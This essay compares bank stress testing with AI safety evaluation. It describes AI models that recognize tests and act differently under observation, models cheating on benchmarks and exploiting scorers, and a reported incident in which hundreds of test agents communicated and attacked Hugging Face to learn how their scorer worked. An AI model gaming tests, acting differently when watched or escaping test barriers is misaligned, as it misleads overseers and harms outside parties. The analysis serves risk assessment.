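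A euro of bank capital absorbs a euro of loss from any cause. If a recession scenario leads a bank to hold capital worth 10% of its assets, the bank can also survive a fraud that costs it 4%. The list of scenarios determines the size of the buffer, but the buffer also covers losses from events that aren't on the list. Capital has limits, as Dexia's shortage of cash showed, but a supervisor who distrusts the scenarios can require more of it.

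Most AI safeguards are specific to the danger that prompted them. A filter trained to recognize questions about pathogens will not stop an attack on a power grid. Broader protections include securing the weights, monitoring everything a model does, releasing it gradually and being able to withdraw it. Withdrawal comes closest to a general buffer, but it works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the developer still controls every copy, which it doesn't once the weights have been stolen or published. These protections also have no common unit, so a regulator can't ask a developer for 2% more of them.

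Insurance or a large reserve could compensate people after a costly software failure, and requiring developers to have either might make them more careful. But neither could make up for an engineered pandemic, and most of the victims would have had no dealings with the developer.

Banks also have a long record of losses, which Frame and colleagues could use to explain why OFHEO's stress test failed. Nobody can do this for an AI-caused catastrophe that has never happened. Stelling and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries learned from their accidents, but that some AI harms might be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to learn. Smaller incidents, such as the months without bioweapon filters, can help, though we may learn little about the worst case from repeated harmless incidents.

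AI systems also change faster than the loans in a bank stress test. A bank's loans change little in a year, whereas Anthropic's most concrete tests lost much of their value between one risk report and the next. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI systems to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Some AI models can also recognize that they are being tested, whereas in a bank stress test the managers can adapt to the test but the loans cannot.

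In banking, the supervisor usually writes the scenario and sets the pass mark, even where banks run the calculations. An AI developer generally chooses which threats to assess, designs the tests, decides what counts as a pass and approves the result. Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. That would remove a conflict of interest, but there would still be nothing like a bank's capital to fall back on if the list was wrong, so an omission of the same size is more dangerous on an AI developer's list than on a bank's.

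## AI systems that adapt to the scenarios they are tested on

A developer can list the right threats, test for each one, and still learn little when a model passes. The developer may have tried many versions and kept one that passed by luck. Training may have improved the model only on cases that resemble the tests. Or the model may recognize a test and behave differently than it does in actual use.

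Learner drivers can pass a driving test in similar ways. One retakes the test until it happens to be easy, another practises only the examiner's usual route, and another drives carefully only when an examiner is in the car. A new route would expose the driver who memorized the old one, but not the one who drives carefully only for examiners.

### Choosing the version that passes

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, all unsafe, and each has a 5% chance of passing the safety test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

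1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

After 14 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is slightly better than even. Even without cheating, a team that adjusts the model after each failure and stops at the first pass has the same odds, unless its adjustments make the model safer.

Versions of one model share most of their training, so their results are unlikely to be fully independent. If all 100 always passed or failed together, the chance of a pass would stay at 5%. The true figure is between 5% and the figure for fully independent results, and an outsider who sees only the released version can't work it out.

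In practice some versions will be safe. If 10 of the 100 are, and each of those has a 95% chance of passing, then on average 9.5 safe versions and 4.5 unsafe ones pass, so almost a third of the versions that pass are unsafe. If the developer requires three independent passes, an unsafe version has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting through, but about 14% of the safe versions are rejected. Repeating the test removes only the luck that varies from run to run, so a version that passes because no scenario contains the situation in which it fails will pass every time.

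Models vary a good deal from run to run, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

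Each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the figures probably overstate how often models fail on simple tasks in general. The exam measures correctness, but the same arithmetic applies to safety. A model that handles a dangerous request safely 97% of the time will usually pass a single trial but mishandle about 30 of the next 1,000 such requests. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, so a developer who tested only with text would have missed most of them.

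### Training for the worst group

Developers can also train a model to do well on every kind of case they have listed. An early method is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all examples. Group DRO sorts the examples into named groups and minimizes the error in whichever group is worst:

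minimize over θ: max over *g* of *E*₉[loss(θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and *E*₉ is the average over the examples in group *g*.

Suppose a hospital network wants a model to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Clinic A supplied 90% of the training examples, clinic B supplied 10%, and clinic C supplied none.

| | Error at A | Error at B | Average error in the data | Error at C |
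|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 8% |
| Second model | 6% | 6% | 6% | 40% |

Ordinary training favours the first model because its average error is lower. Group DRO favours the second, which is much better for patients at clinic B. Neither method uses the last column, and at clinic C the second model makes five times as many errors as the first.

Group DRO protects some cases that nobody named, because Sagawa and colleagues define its target as any mixture of the groups. If a new clinic's patients were 70% like those at A and 30% like those at B, the second model's error there would still be 6%. The worst mixture puts all its weight on a single group, so checking each group separately is enough. Artzner and colleagues' theorem on coherent risk measures has the same form. The same limit also applies, because clinic C gets no weight in any mixture.

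Sagawa and colleagues also discuss a broader target that includes every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. This protects against more kinds of change, but it can make a model overly pessimistic by preparing it for implausible cases. They warn that even for the named groups, low error in training does not guarantee low error on new examples.

Later work has found further limits to group DRO. *Topology-aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports preliminary results in which the method concentrated on the groups with the highest errors, which were not necessarily those most closely connected to unseen cases. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits. An adversary searched for the hardest new setting consistent with the data and the researchers' causal assumptions.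 Group DRO's error in that setting was much larger than standard benchmarks show.

*A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) still describes group DRO as assuming that the groups together cover all the data points. A dataset can meet that assumption even if it contains no data from clinic C.

Training on CVaR doesn't require anyone to name the groups. With 100,000 examples and a 5% tail, the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its average error on the 5,000 examples it currently handles worst. These may include a small group that nobody had noticed, which is an advantage over group DRO, but they may also include mistakes in the data. If 2% of the examples have the wrong label, a good model's predictions will differ from those labels, and these examples could make up two-fifths of the tail.

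CVaR training, like group DRO, does not account for a case with no example in the data, because there is no error to average. For a language model, the listed cases might be requests about weapons, hacking and self-harm. Either method could make the model safer on all three while its behaviour in an unlisted area got worse.

### Whether models recognize tests

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked inside six models with downloadable weights for signs that they recognize tests. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. From the differences they built a probe, a simple formula that scores how test-like a prompt appears to the model. They then tried the probe on ordinary chats and on questions from an honesty benchmark.

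At each model's best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given a random test question and a random ordinary chat, it would rank the two correctly more than 70% of the time. Reporting only the best of many layers inflates the result a little, because the highest score is likely to be high partly by chance, although a comparison with random probes suggested that the signal was real. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chats in style and subject, so the probe may partly reflect those differences.

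The models rarely mentioned being in a test. Another model judged 3,000 answers from each of the six models and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers. The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test.

Developers often count how many times a model mentions that it is being tested, so a model that recognizes a test without saying so is a practical problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

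| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Mentions alone would suggest that recognition had fallen. The higher figures are also imperfect, because asking a model whether it is being tested may prompt the suspicion.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, without discussing in its reasoning whether the prompt was one. With a system prompt that reminded it to do this, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It did so for only 5% of answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers use to test safety, and 14.8% of answers in ordinary chats. This is mildly reassuring about HarmBench, since the model apparently took most of its questions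 for real requests.

The researchers then checked whether existing tools could predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. They tried ten probes and two other kinds of tool, and none worked reliably. This is compatible with Heidari and colleagues' result, because their probe separated prompts by where they came from, whereas Donnelly and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had recognized a particular prompt as a test.

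Models from more than one developer can recognize when they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results.

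### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. To check this, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it acts differently.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied training against scheming, meaning the pursuit of goals that a model hides from its developers and users. According to Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. This makes good results on cases unlike the training ones harder to interpret. A new case can have a different story, tools and temptation and still look like a test. If the model behaves well because the case looks like a test, the result does not show that its training will carry over to real work.

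Other experiments have found smaller or less consistent effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite one on reasoning models with downloadable weights, in which adding or removing such thoughts had at most a small effect on the answers. In another, making models more or less aware of a test changed their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares the decisions six models at OpenAI made in safety tests with similar decisions they made in production. The decisions arose during long tasks, when an AI agent ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only under observation.

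The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. When Hsu and Arnesen changed the instructions, telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but giving it a purpose for the test made a large one. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the success rate in opposite directions. A test can therefore mislead even when the model isn't hiding anything, because the model may be trying to pass while mistaken about the test's purpose.

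Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then added a line to the prompt identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work tentative, and chose that line because it had the largest effect in earlier experiments, so other wordings might have less effect.

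Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task, and in some benchmark runs its description of a solution gave different numbers from its code. A low cheating rate on obvious traps seems to be weak evidence of how a model will behave on less obvious ones.

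Anthropic publishes measurements of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's report on Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Reviewers with access to the model's internal activity judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the report gives little idea of how behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is fair because a reader can't correct a test result for awareness without knowing whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

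### How far tests and training carry over

Hsu and Arnesen's results also support testing, because their tests made the models look worse than they were in production. A developer who relied on those tests would have been too cautious. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test and production behaviour directly, which could let it adjust later test results, much as Frame and colleagues used real defaults to measure the errors in OFHEO's model. But an adjustment based on everyday decisions may not hold for rare and dangerous ones, because production records contain few or none of them.

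Training can affect a model's behavior in cases that look nothing like the training material. Donnelly and colleagues first trained their model on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional company whose models add § to their answers during tests. The documents mostly described the rule rather than giving the model practice in following it. Yet after this stage, the model added the symbol to its own answers when it classified its situation as a test. A model might learn a safety rule in the same way and apply it to situations that the developer never listed.

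After a second round of training on ordinary capability and safety benchmarks, the finished model followed the rule unevenly. When its instructions stated that it was in a test, it added the symbol in 94.3% of answers on HarmBench. The figure was 6.3% on AgentHarm, which tests models that carry out tasks with tools, and 0.4% on another set of agent tasks. One likely reason is that agent tasks looked too different from the material in the second round. A developer who had checked the rule only on questions and answers would have thought the model had learned it thoroughly.

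### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

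Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and most seem to have joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had reached their answers, and they wanted to get past that check, which OpenAI had not included in its version of the test. As in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, a wrong idea of what the test measured strongly affected behaviour.

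The investigators inferred these motives from messages and from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They had only six days on site, relied heavily on AI to read the material, and could not question the main model involved. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the two sides agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions. METR says OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. The evidence about what happened that week is fairly good, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

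Published threat models had covered parts of this. OpenAI's framework tracked cyberattacks, the EU code lists loss of control, and one of Meta's scenarios was an AI break-in at a company. The attack probably required no new level of skill. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that existing models were already known to have the cyber abilities it took. But none of the company frameworks discussed earlier seems to have described hundreds of separate agents working together during a test to find out how the test was scored.

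Ajeya Cotra, a specialist who helped investigate the incident, did not expect it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that she had assumed a few agents had broken out separately to steal answers. She adds that six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. The list included the general danger, but in a much milder form, so the incident is closer to an understated scenario than an absent one.

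There had also been warnings. OpenAI's report on the incident has a section on agents communicating in unexpected ways in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Each was smaller than the attack in July, but together they were a good reason to reconsider how many agents might take part and how far they might go. The companies had also mostly listed what a model might do after release or inside the company, and treated tests as a way to find out. But these agents did real damage while OpenAI was still testing them, whereas a bank's stress test is only a calculation and cannot cause a loss.

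## Methods for reaching beyond the list

Before the attack on Hugging Face, a developer could have started from the outcome, an AI test that damages an outside company, and asked what would have to happen first. The answers would probably have included agents finding a way to communicate and a weak point in the barrier around the test, though these are easy to name in hindsight. People who ask only what an agent might do next tend to stop at incidents like those already on record. Starting from the damage forces them to keep looking until they find causes large enough to produce it.

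### Starting from the failure

In what banks call a reverse stress test, the analyst picks a failure or a loss and then looks for one or more courses of events that could cause it. The European Central Bank (ECB) had 110 banks carry one out in 2026, and *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB Banking Supervision, 2026) reports the results.

Each bank had to find geopolitical events that would lower its main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. Over the past 15 to 20 years, the median annual loss for European banking sectors, counting only years in which they lost capital, was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. The bank traced how the events would affect its loans, income and funding, and described how it would respond. It could not assume any new government support.

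Because the ECB fixed the size of the loss, no bank could choose a scenario that cost it little, so the method works well against understatement. It also removes a common reason for excluding an event, that it seems too unlikely. Even a banker who thinks nothing could cause such a loss has to name the most likely event that would.

The method helps less with events missing from the list, because the bank's own staff still have to think of the causes. About a quarter of the banks named a Middle East conflict that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a sea route for much of the world's oil. They more often named an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, or tension around Taiwan. After the strait closed in 2026, Pielichata (2026) reported in *Crisis?* that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. This is a limited criticism, because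 the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario that mattered most to it, which need not be the likeliest, and a bank that had worked through a different energy shock would have learned much the same about its loans to factories and hauliers.

Fixing the loss in advance makes the resulting scenario hard to interpret. If a bank needs a record fall in house prices to lose three percentage points, it may be very safe or its model may understate the effect of bad conditions, and the scenario alone does not show which. The ECB also found that some banks' scenarios had no clear connection to their most exposed loans. Many banks planned similar rescue measures, which would work less well if they all tried them at once. The exercise worked back from a bad year rather than a collapse, since a bank that starts at 15% still has 12% after a three-point fall.

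Meta's AI safety framework also works backward from outcomes to causes. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, and maps the chains of causes that could lead to each. But someone still has to think of the outcomes. This is easy for a bank, because anything that ruins it must drain its capital or its cash. An AI developer has no such common measure. The outcome "many people die" covers most catastrophes but is too vague to work back from, and a specific one such as "large-scale fraud" leaves out nearly everything else.

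Engineers have a similar tool, the fishbone diagram, which puts an event at the head of a fish and its possible causes along the bones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) repeats earlier advice that the diagram is useful when AI risks are highly uncertain but works poorly when causes reinforce each other. Competition between developers is an example, since each company's haste is both a cause and an effect of the others'.

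### The likeliest failure and the worst plausible loss

A bank can make a reverse stress test more precise if it has probabilities for whatever drives its losses. Suppose it loses €3 billion for each standard deviation by which house prices fall and €4 billion for each standard deviation by which office prices fall. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much a price normally varies.) The two prices move independently and follow normal distributions, and a loss of €15 billion would ruin the bank. Many combinations produce exactly that loss, including these three:

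| Fall in house prices | Fall in office prices | Likelihood compared with the likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 standard deviations | 2.4 standard deviations | 100% |
| 2.6 | 1.8 | 61% |
| 0 | 3.75 | 8% |

A bank that looked only for the most likely failure would prepare mainly for a slump in offices. It would overlook the second row, a slump mainly in housing that is more than half as likely. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) addresses this by keeping every failure scenario nearly as likely as the most likely one.

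Conversely, an analyst can fix how implausible a scenario may be and look for the largest loss. Thomas Breuer and his co-authors developed this approach, according to *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (2020). *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) treats it and reverse stress testing as related lines of research. For the bank, both methods lead to the scenario in the first row of the table. That scenario lies exactly three standard deviations from normal conditions, because 1.8² + 2.4² = 3², and has the largest loss of all the scenarios within that distance.

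A risk manager who skips the search and lowers both prices by three standard deviations gets a loss of €21 billion, from a scenario about 90 times less likely than the one in the first row. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* warns that analysts generally set the size of each shock separately, so the combination can be far less plausible than any of its parts.

Worst-case search is a good remedy for understatement, because it finds damaging combinations of familiar factors that nobody would have picked by hand. But it searches only the factors the analyst has chosen, and only within a chosen distance from normal. If the analyst adds factors without widening that limit, the search covers a smaller share of possible outcomes. A limit of three standard deviations covers 98.9% of outcomes with two independent factors, but only 47% with ten. And if none of the factors represents a cyberattack,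 the search cannot find one, however wide the limit.

Csiszár and Breuer (2015), in *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models*, search over whole sets of probabilities instead of single scenarios. The analyst supplies a baseline and a limit on how far the probabilities may depart from it, and gets back the set with the worst average result. One way to measure the departure is relative entropy. With that measure, the worst case usually multiplies each scenario's baseline probability *p*ₖ by a factor that grows with its loss *L*ₖ:

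*q*ₖ is proportional to *p*ₖ × exp(θ*L*ₖ)

Here θ is larger when the limit is looser. A scenario with a baseline probability of zero stays at zero for every θ, as it does under CVaR.

Few people know intuitively where to set the limit on relative entropy. Suppose the baseline has a 1% chance of losing €100 and otherwise no loss, so the average loss is €1. A limit of 0.004 allows the average to double to €2, and a limit of 0.14 allows it to reach about €10. Csiszár and Breuer study how the worst case changes with the limit, so an analyst can at least report several answers instead of one.

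### Letting an algorithm hunt for failures

Some systems are too complicated for a formula, but engineers can simulate them. If two aircraft nearly collide in one simulated encounter in a million, an engineer will need a million random runs, on average, to see a near-collision. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to steer the simulation towards failures like this one.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a test, using the method of that name, of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing to tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The engineer supplies a simulator, a definition of failure and a set of disturbances that the algorithm may control. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), failure means that two planes pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator modeled sensors, aircraft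 and pilots, so the algorithm controlled them indirectly, by choosing the seeds for the simulator's random events.

The algorithm scores an encounter by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of its steps, and applies an unlimited penalty if the planes stay a safe distance apart. Adding logarithms ranks encounters in the same order as multiplying probabilities. A near-collision that needs three mishaps, each with a one in ten chance, has a probability of one in 1,000, so it ranks above one that needs a single event with a one in 100,000 chance. The algorithm produces step-by-step descriptions of the most likely failures, which an engineer can replay and study.

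The testers tried encounters with two and three aircraft. They also searched for differences between ACAS X and the older system it was replacing. This comparison is useful because a new system can be safer on average and still fail in situations the old one handled. The testers passed their findings to the development team.

The search can find failures that nobody imagined, but only if the simulator can produce them. If every simulated aircraft reports its position, the search will never find a collision with one that does not. The search also depends on how failure is defined. If failure means that two planes pass within 500 feet of each other, a pass at 501 feet does not count, even if it frightens the passengers. The team also has to search again after each repair. Otherwise the failures already found become another fixed list, and fixing them may shift the weakness to a case the list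 omits.

### Reserving probability for an unknown loss

The methods so far all produce a description of an event. An assessor can instead allow for an unlisted event without describing it. Suppose this event has probability ε and would cause a loss of at most *M*, where *M* is at least as large as any listed loss. Because CVaR is monotonic, it reaches its maximum when the unlisted event causes a loss of exactly *M*.

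If ε is no more than 1 − α, the size of the tail that CVaR averages, the unknown event fills a share ε/(1 − α) of it and the worst listed losses fill the rest. Writing *A* for the average of those listed losses,

CVaR = ε*M*/(1 − α) + (1 − α − ε)*A*/(1 − α)

If ε is larger than 1 − α, the unknown event fills the whole tail and CVaR equals *M*. With the hundred listed losses and the extra loss of 10,000, the formula gives 1,000 + 90 = 1,090, the same as before.

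The baker, who uses the worst 5% of cases, might reserve a 1% probability for an unknown event. The listed losses then contribute €43,880, and the rest depends only on *M*.

| Largest possible unknown loss | CVaR |
|---|---|
| €300,000 | €103,880 |
| €3 million | €643,880 |
| €30 million | €6,043,880 |

If nobody can put an upper limit on *M*, CVaR has no upper limit either, however small ε is. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing €1 trillion would add €20 million to the baker's figure. An estimate of the missing mass could help with ε but not with *M*, because it does not measure severity. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors of AI systems to leave a margin for unforeseen risks, which requires a judgement about both ε and *M*.

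Such a reserve covers both absent and excluded events, since it doesn't matter why an event is missing. But it doesn't stop an optimizer from exploiting the list. With the same reserve for both flour suppliers, the baker's CVaR is about €104,000 with the supplier that tests for contamination and €96,000 with the one that guarantees its price, so the optimizer still picks the untested flour. To change that, the baker would have to set a higher ε for the second supplier, which means thinking about what harm its flour might cause.

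### Limiting how far the truth may lie from the sample

A Wasserstein ball is another way to allow for the probabilities being wrong, and it needs no separate *M*. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves along the scale of losses. A ball of radius *r* contains every distribution within a distance *r* of the original.

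To raise CVaR by an amount *d*, someone has to move the whole tail, which holds 1 − α of the sand, by an average of at least *d*. That takes at least (1 − α)*d* of work. The highest CVaR in the ball is therefore

CVaR of the sample + *r*/(1 − α)

if losses can be arbitrarily large. For the hundred losses from 1 to 100, a radius of 10 gives a 99% CVaR of at most 100 + 10/0.01, or 1,100. That is just enough to cover the unlisted loss of 10,000 with a probability of 0.1%.

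The ball gives a finite answer because the radius limits probability and size together, so probability can be moved to a very large loss only if the amount moved is small. But choosing the radius then requires the judgement that previously went into choosing ε and *M*. If the unlisted loss were 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, covering it would take a radius of about 1,000. Analysts often choose a smaller radius when they have more data. This makes sense for ordinary sampling error, but it means that a long record without catastrophes leads to the least protection against events that have not happened yet.

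The choice of distance also matters, and Embrechts and colleagues list several options. Under a distance that measures only differences in probability, a model that omits a one-in-a-thousand disaster is almost correct, even if the disaster would bankrupt the firm. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for the size of the loss, so it is the better choice for catastrophes.

Robust measures can also restrain an optimizer. *Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization* (Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda, 2013) shows that minimizing a worst-case version of CVaR amounts to minimizing the ordinary estimate plus a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 2% of the total value held and sold short. In the earlier example with two assets, the portfolio with €10,000 in A and €9,900 of B sold short had a measured risk of −€197. A penalty of €398 raises its score to €201. Holding €100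 of A scores only €3, so the optimizer now ranks it above the larger portfolio, even though the list still omits the scenario in which the larger portfolio loses €496.

A simplified version of the method that also models the common factors behind asset prices did better in tests than ordinary CVaR minimization on several measures, including CVaR itself. But the protection is limited. If selling earthquake insurance earns 5% in every listed scenario, a 2% penalty still leaves a profit, and the optimizer will sell as much as it can.

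### Asking who can stop what

Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, helped develop system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands instead of broken parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that a loss can occur even when every component works properly.

The analyst begins with the losses to avoid. She then draws a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and information running back up. For each command, she asks whether it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it in the wrong situation, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it too long or stop it too soon. Finally, she works out how each unsafe case could arise.

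Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. Their diagram has a safety team and a software engineer above the agent, and the company's code below it. One unsafe command is a shutdown order that comes after the agent has done damage. The order may be late because the safety team sees the danger but has to wait for company approval, or because the warning sits in a queue. Testing the model would not reveal either problem, because neither is a fault in the model.

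They also used a related method, systems-theoretic early concept analysis, to check whether published safety frameworks and laws describe a complete system of control. The analysis produced about 50 findings. The documents named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict a system, and nobody responsible for reporting incidents. They named someone who could temporarily expand a deployment before an audit, but nobody who could shrink one. The companies may well have people in these roles without mentioning them, though some of the missing roles concern duties that California's law imposes.

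A third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), looks at how ordinary work can weaken safeguards without anything breaking. Exceptions to the rules pile up, and staff switch off alerts that have never caught anything. The agent writes more code each month, and eventually many of the tests that check its work, while the number of human reviewers stays the same. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside the code tend to confirm the explanation instead of examining the code afresh. Because these changes come from the same pressures, several safeguards can fail together.

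Developers' lists of threats contain little of this, because most of it is a reason to think that the safeguards against every listed threat are weaker than the company assumes, rather than a new threat. STPA and similar methods are therefore particularly useful for catching understated risks. They can also find scenarios missing from the list if the diagram includes the people and machines involved.

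Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they have not confirmed that any of these problems exists at a real company. They also did not estimate how likely or serious each one is. Other analysts might have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. Many of the candidate scenarios came from language models, and this could have skewed the selection. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it would be a poor guide to agents like those at OpenAI that were looking for a way past a scorer.

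### Red teams and incident reports

Open-ended red teaming does not require a diagram. It produces a collection of examples, and somebody then has to decide whether an odd one is a curiosity or the first sign of a new kind of risk, a step that is easy to neglect. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 developers' frameworks committed the company to using red-team findings to update its risk models. A red team could therefore discover something new while the company went on assessing the same three threats.

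A company could also have two red teams work separately and then compare their findings, as the auditors did with the two defence contractors' lists. Even if the findings largely overlapped, both teams could have missed dangers that appear only after months of use or with thousands of agents at work, because red teams don't test for that long or at that scale.

Incident reports record what happens in real use. They help most when a list includes an event but understates its severity, because small incidents often show how a larger one could develop. Ziosi and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most common or most harmful ones. They add that published taxonomies of AI risk help people avoid blind spots but can look more complete than they are.

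Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their own failures, a problem that aviation has partly solved. American pilots can report mistakes to NASA's confidential programme, and in return the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. For AI, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summary figures, such as how long it takes to act on an alert, and give the details to an auditor in confidence. This would help show whether safeguards were deteriorating, which a framework document cannot do.

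### Protections that need no scenario

The methods above all improve either the description of what might happen or the estimate of risk, but some protections require neither. International rules limit banks' leverage by requiring capital of at least 3% of their total assets and similar commitments, whatever the assets are. A bank with €100 billion of assets needs €3 billion of capital even if its modelled risk is almost zero. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's fixed minimum capital requirement worked the same way, and was stricter than their stress test but still too low.

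Such rules are blunt. A leverage limit requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling casino. If the bond pays 3% and the loan pays 9%, a bank at its limit can earn more by selling the bond and making the loan, without changing its leverage. In April 2020, large American banks were taking in so many deposits and government bonds that the limit threatened to restrict them in the middle of a crisis. The Federal Reserve temporarily excluded those bonds and the banks' deposits at the Fed from the calculation. Regulators therefore use the leverage limit alongside capital rules that do depend on risk, so that a bank has to get round both.

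A fixed margin has similar strengths. Since 1974, US rules have required investors to pay at least half the price of most shares in cash, so a broker who lends the other half is safe against a sudden fall of up to 50% from any cause. Aircraft designers make structures strong enough for one and a half times the greatest load they expect. The drawbacks are idle money in one case and extra weight in the other. A margin also protects against only one kind of failure, so a stronger wing does not help if the software is faulty.

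An AI developer can build a margin into its tests by acting before a model reaches a dangerous level. If the danger starts at a score of 60 and models can gain 10 points between tests, the developer should act at 50. Stelling and colleagues recommend such margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. However, a margin doesn't help with a dangerous capability that nobody is testing for.

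Releasing a system in stages comes closer to protecting against any kind of incident, listed or not. Suppose a developer gives a model to 1,000 people for a month and sees no serious incident. At the usual 95% confidence level, she can rule out a monthly rate above about 3 incidents per 1,000 users. If she then went straight to a million users, there could be about 3,000 incidents in the next month. If she goes to 10,000 first, there should be no more than about 30 before she can stop and investigate. Getting to a million in tenfold steps takes three months. Most customers go without the product during that time, and competitors may release theirs first.

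The arithmetic works when each harm is small and appears quickly. It fails if one user in the first thousand can cause a catastrophe, if the harm takes a year to appear, or if early users differ from later ones, as employees and invited testers usually do. A model that behaves well only when closely watched could also pass every stage.

Staged release is useful only if the developer can stop. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which leaves companies considerable freedom not to take them. These frameworks also do not make clear who has the final decision. The developer must also be able to stop quickly. If an agent makes two changes a minute and its monitor runs half an hour behind, the agent will make 60 changes before the monitor can raise an alarm. A developer with a clean copy of the code can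 undo those changes, but cannot recall a message that the agent has already sent.

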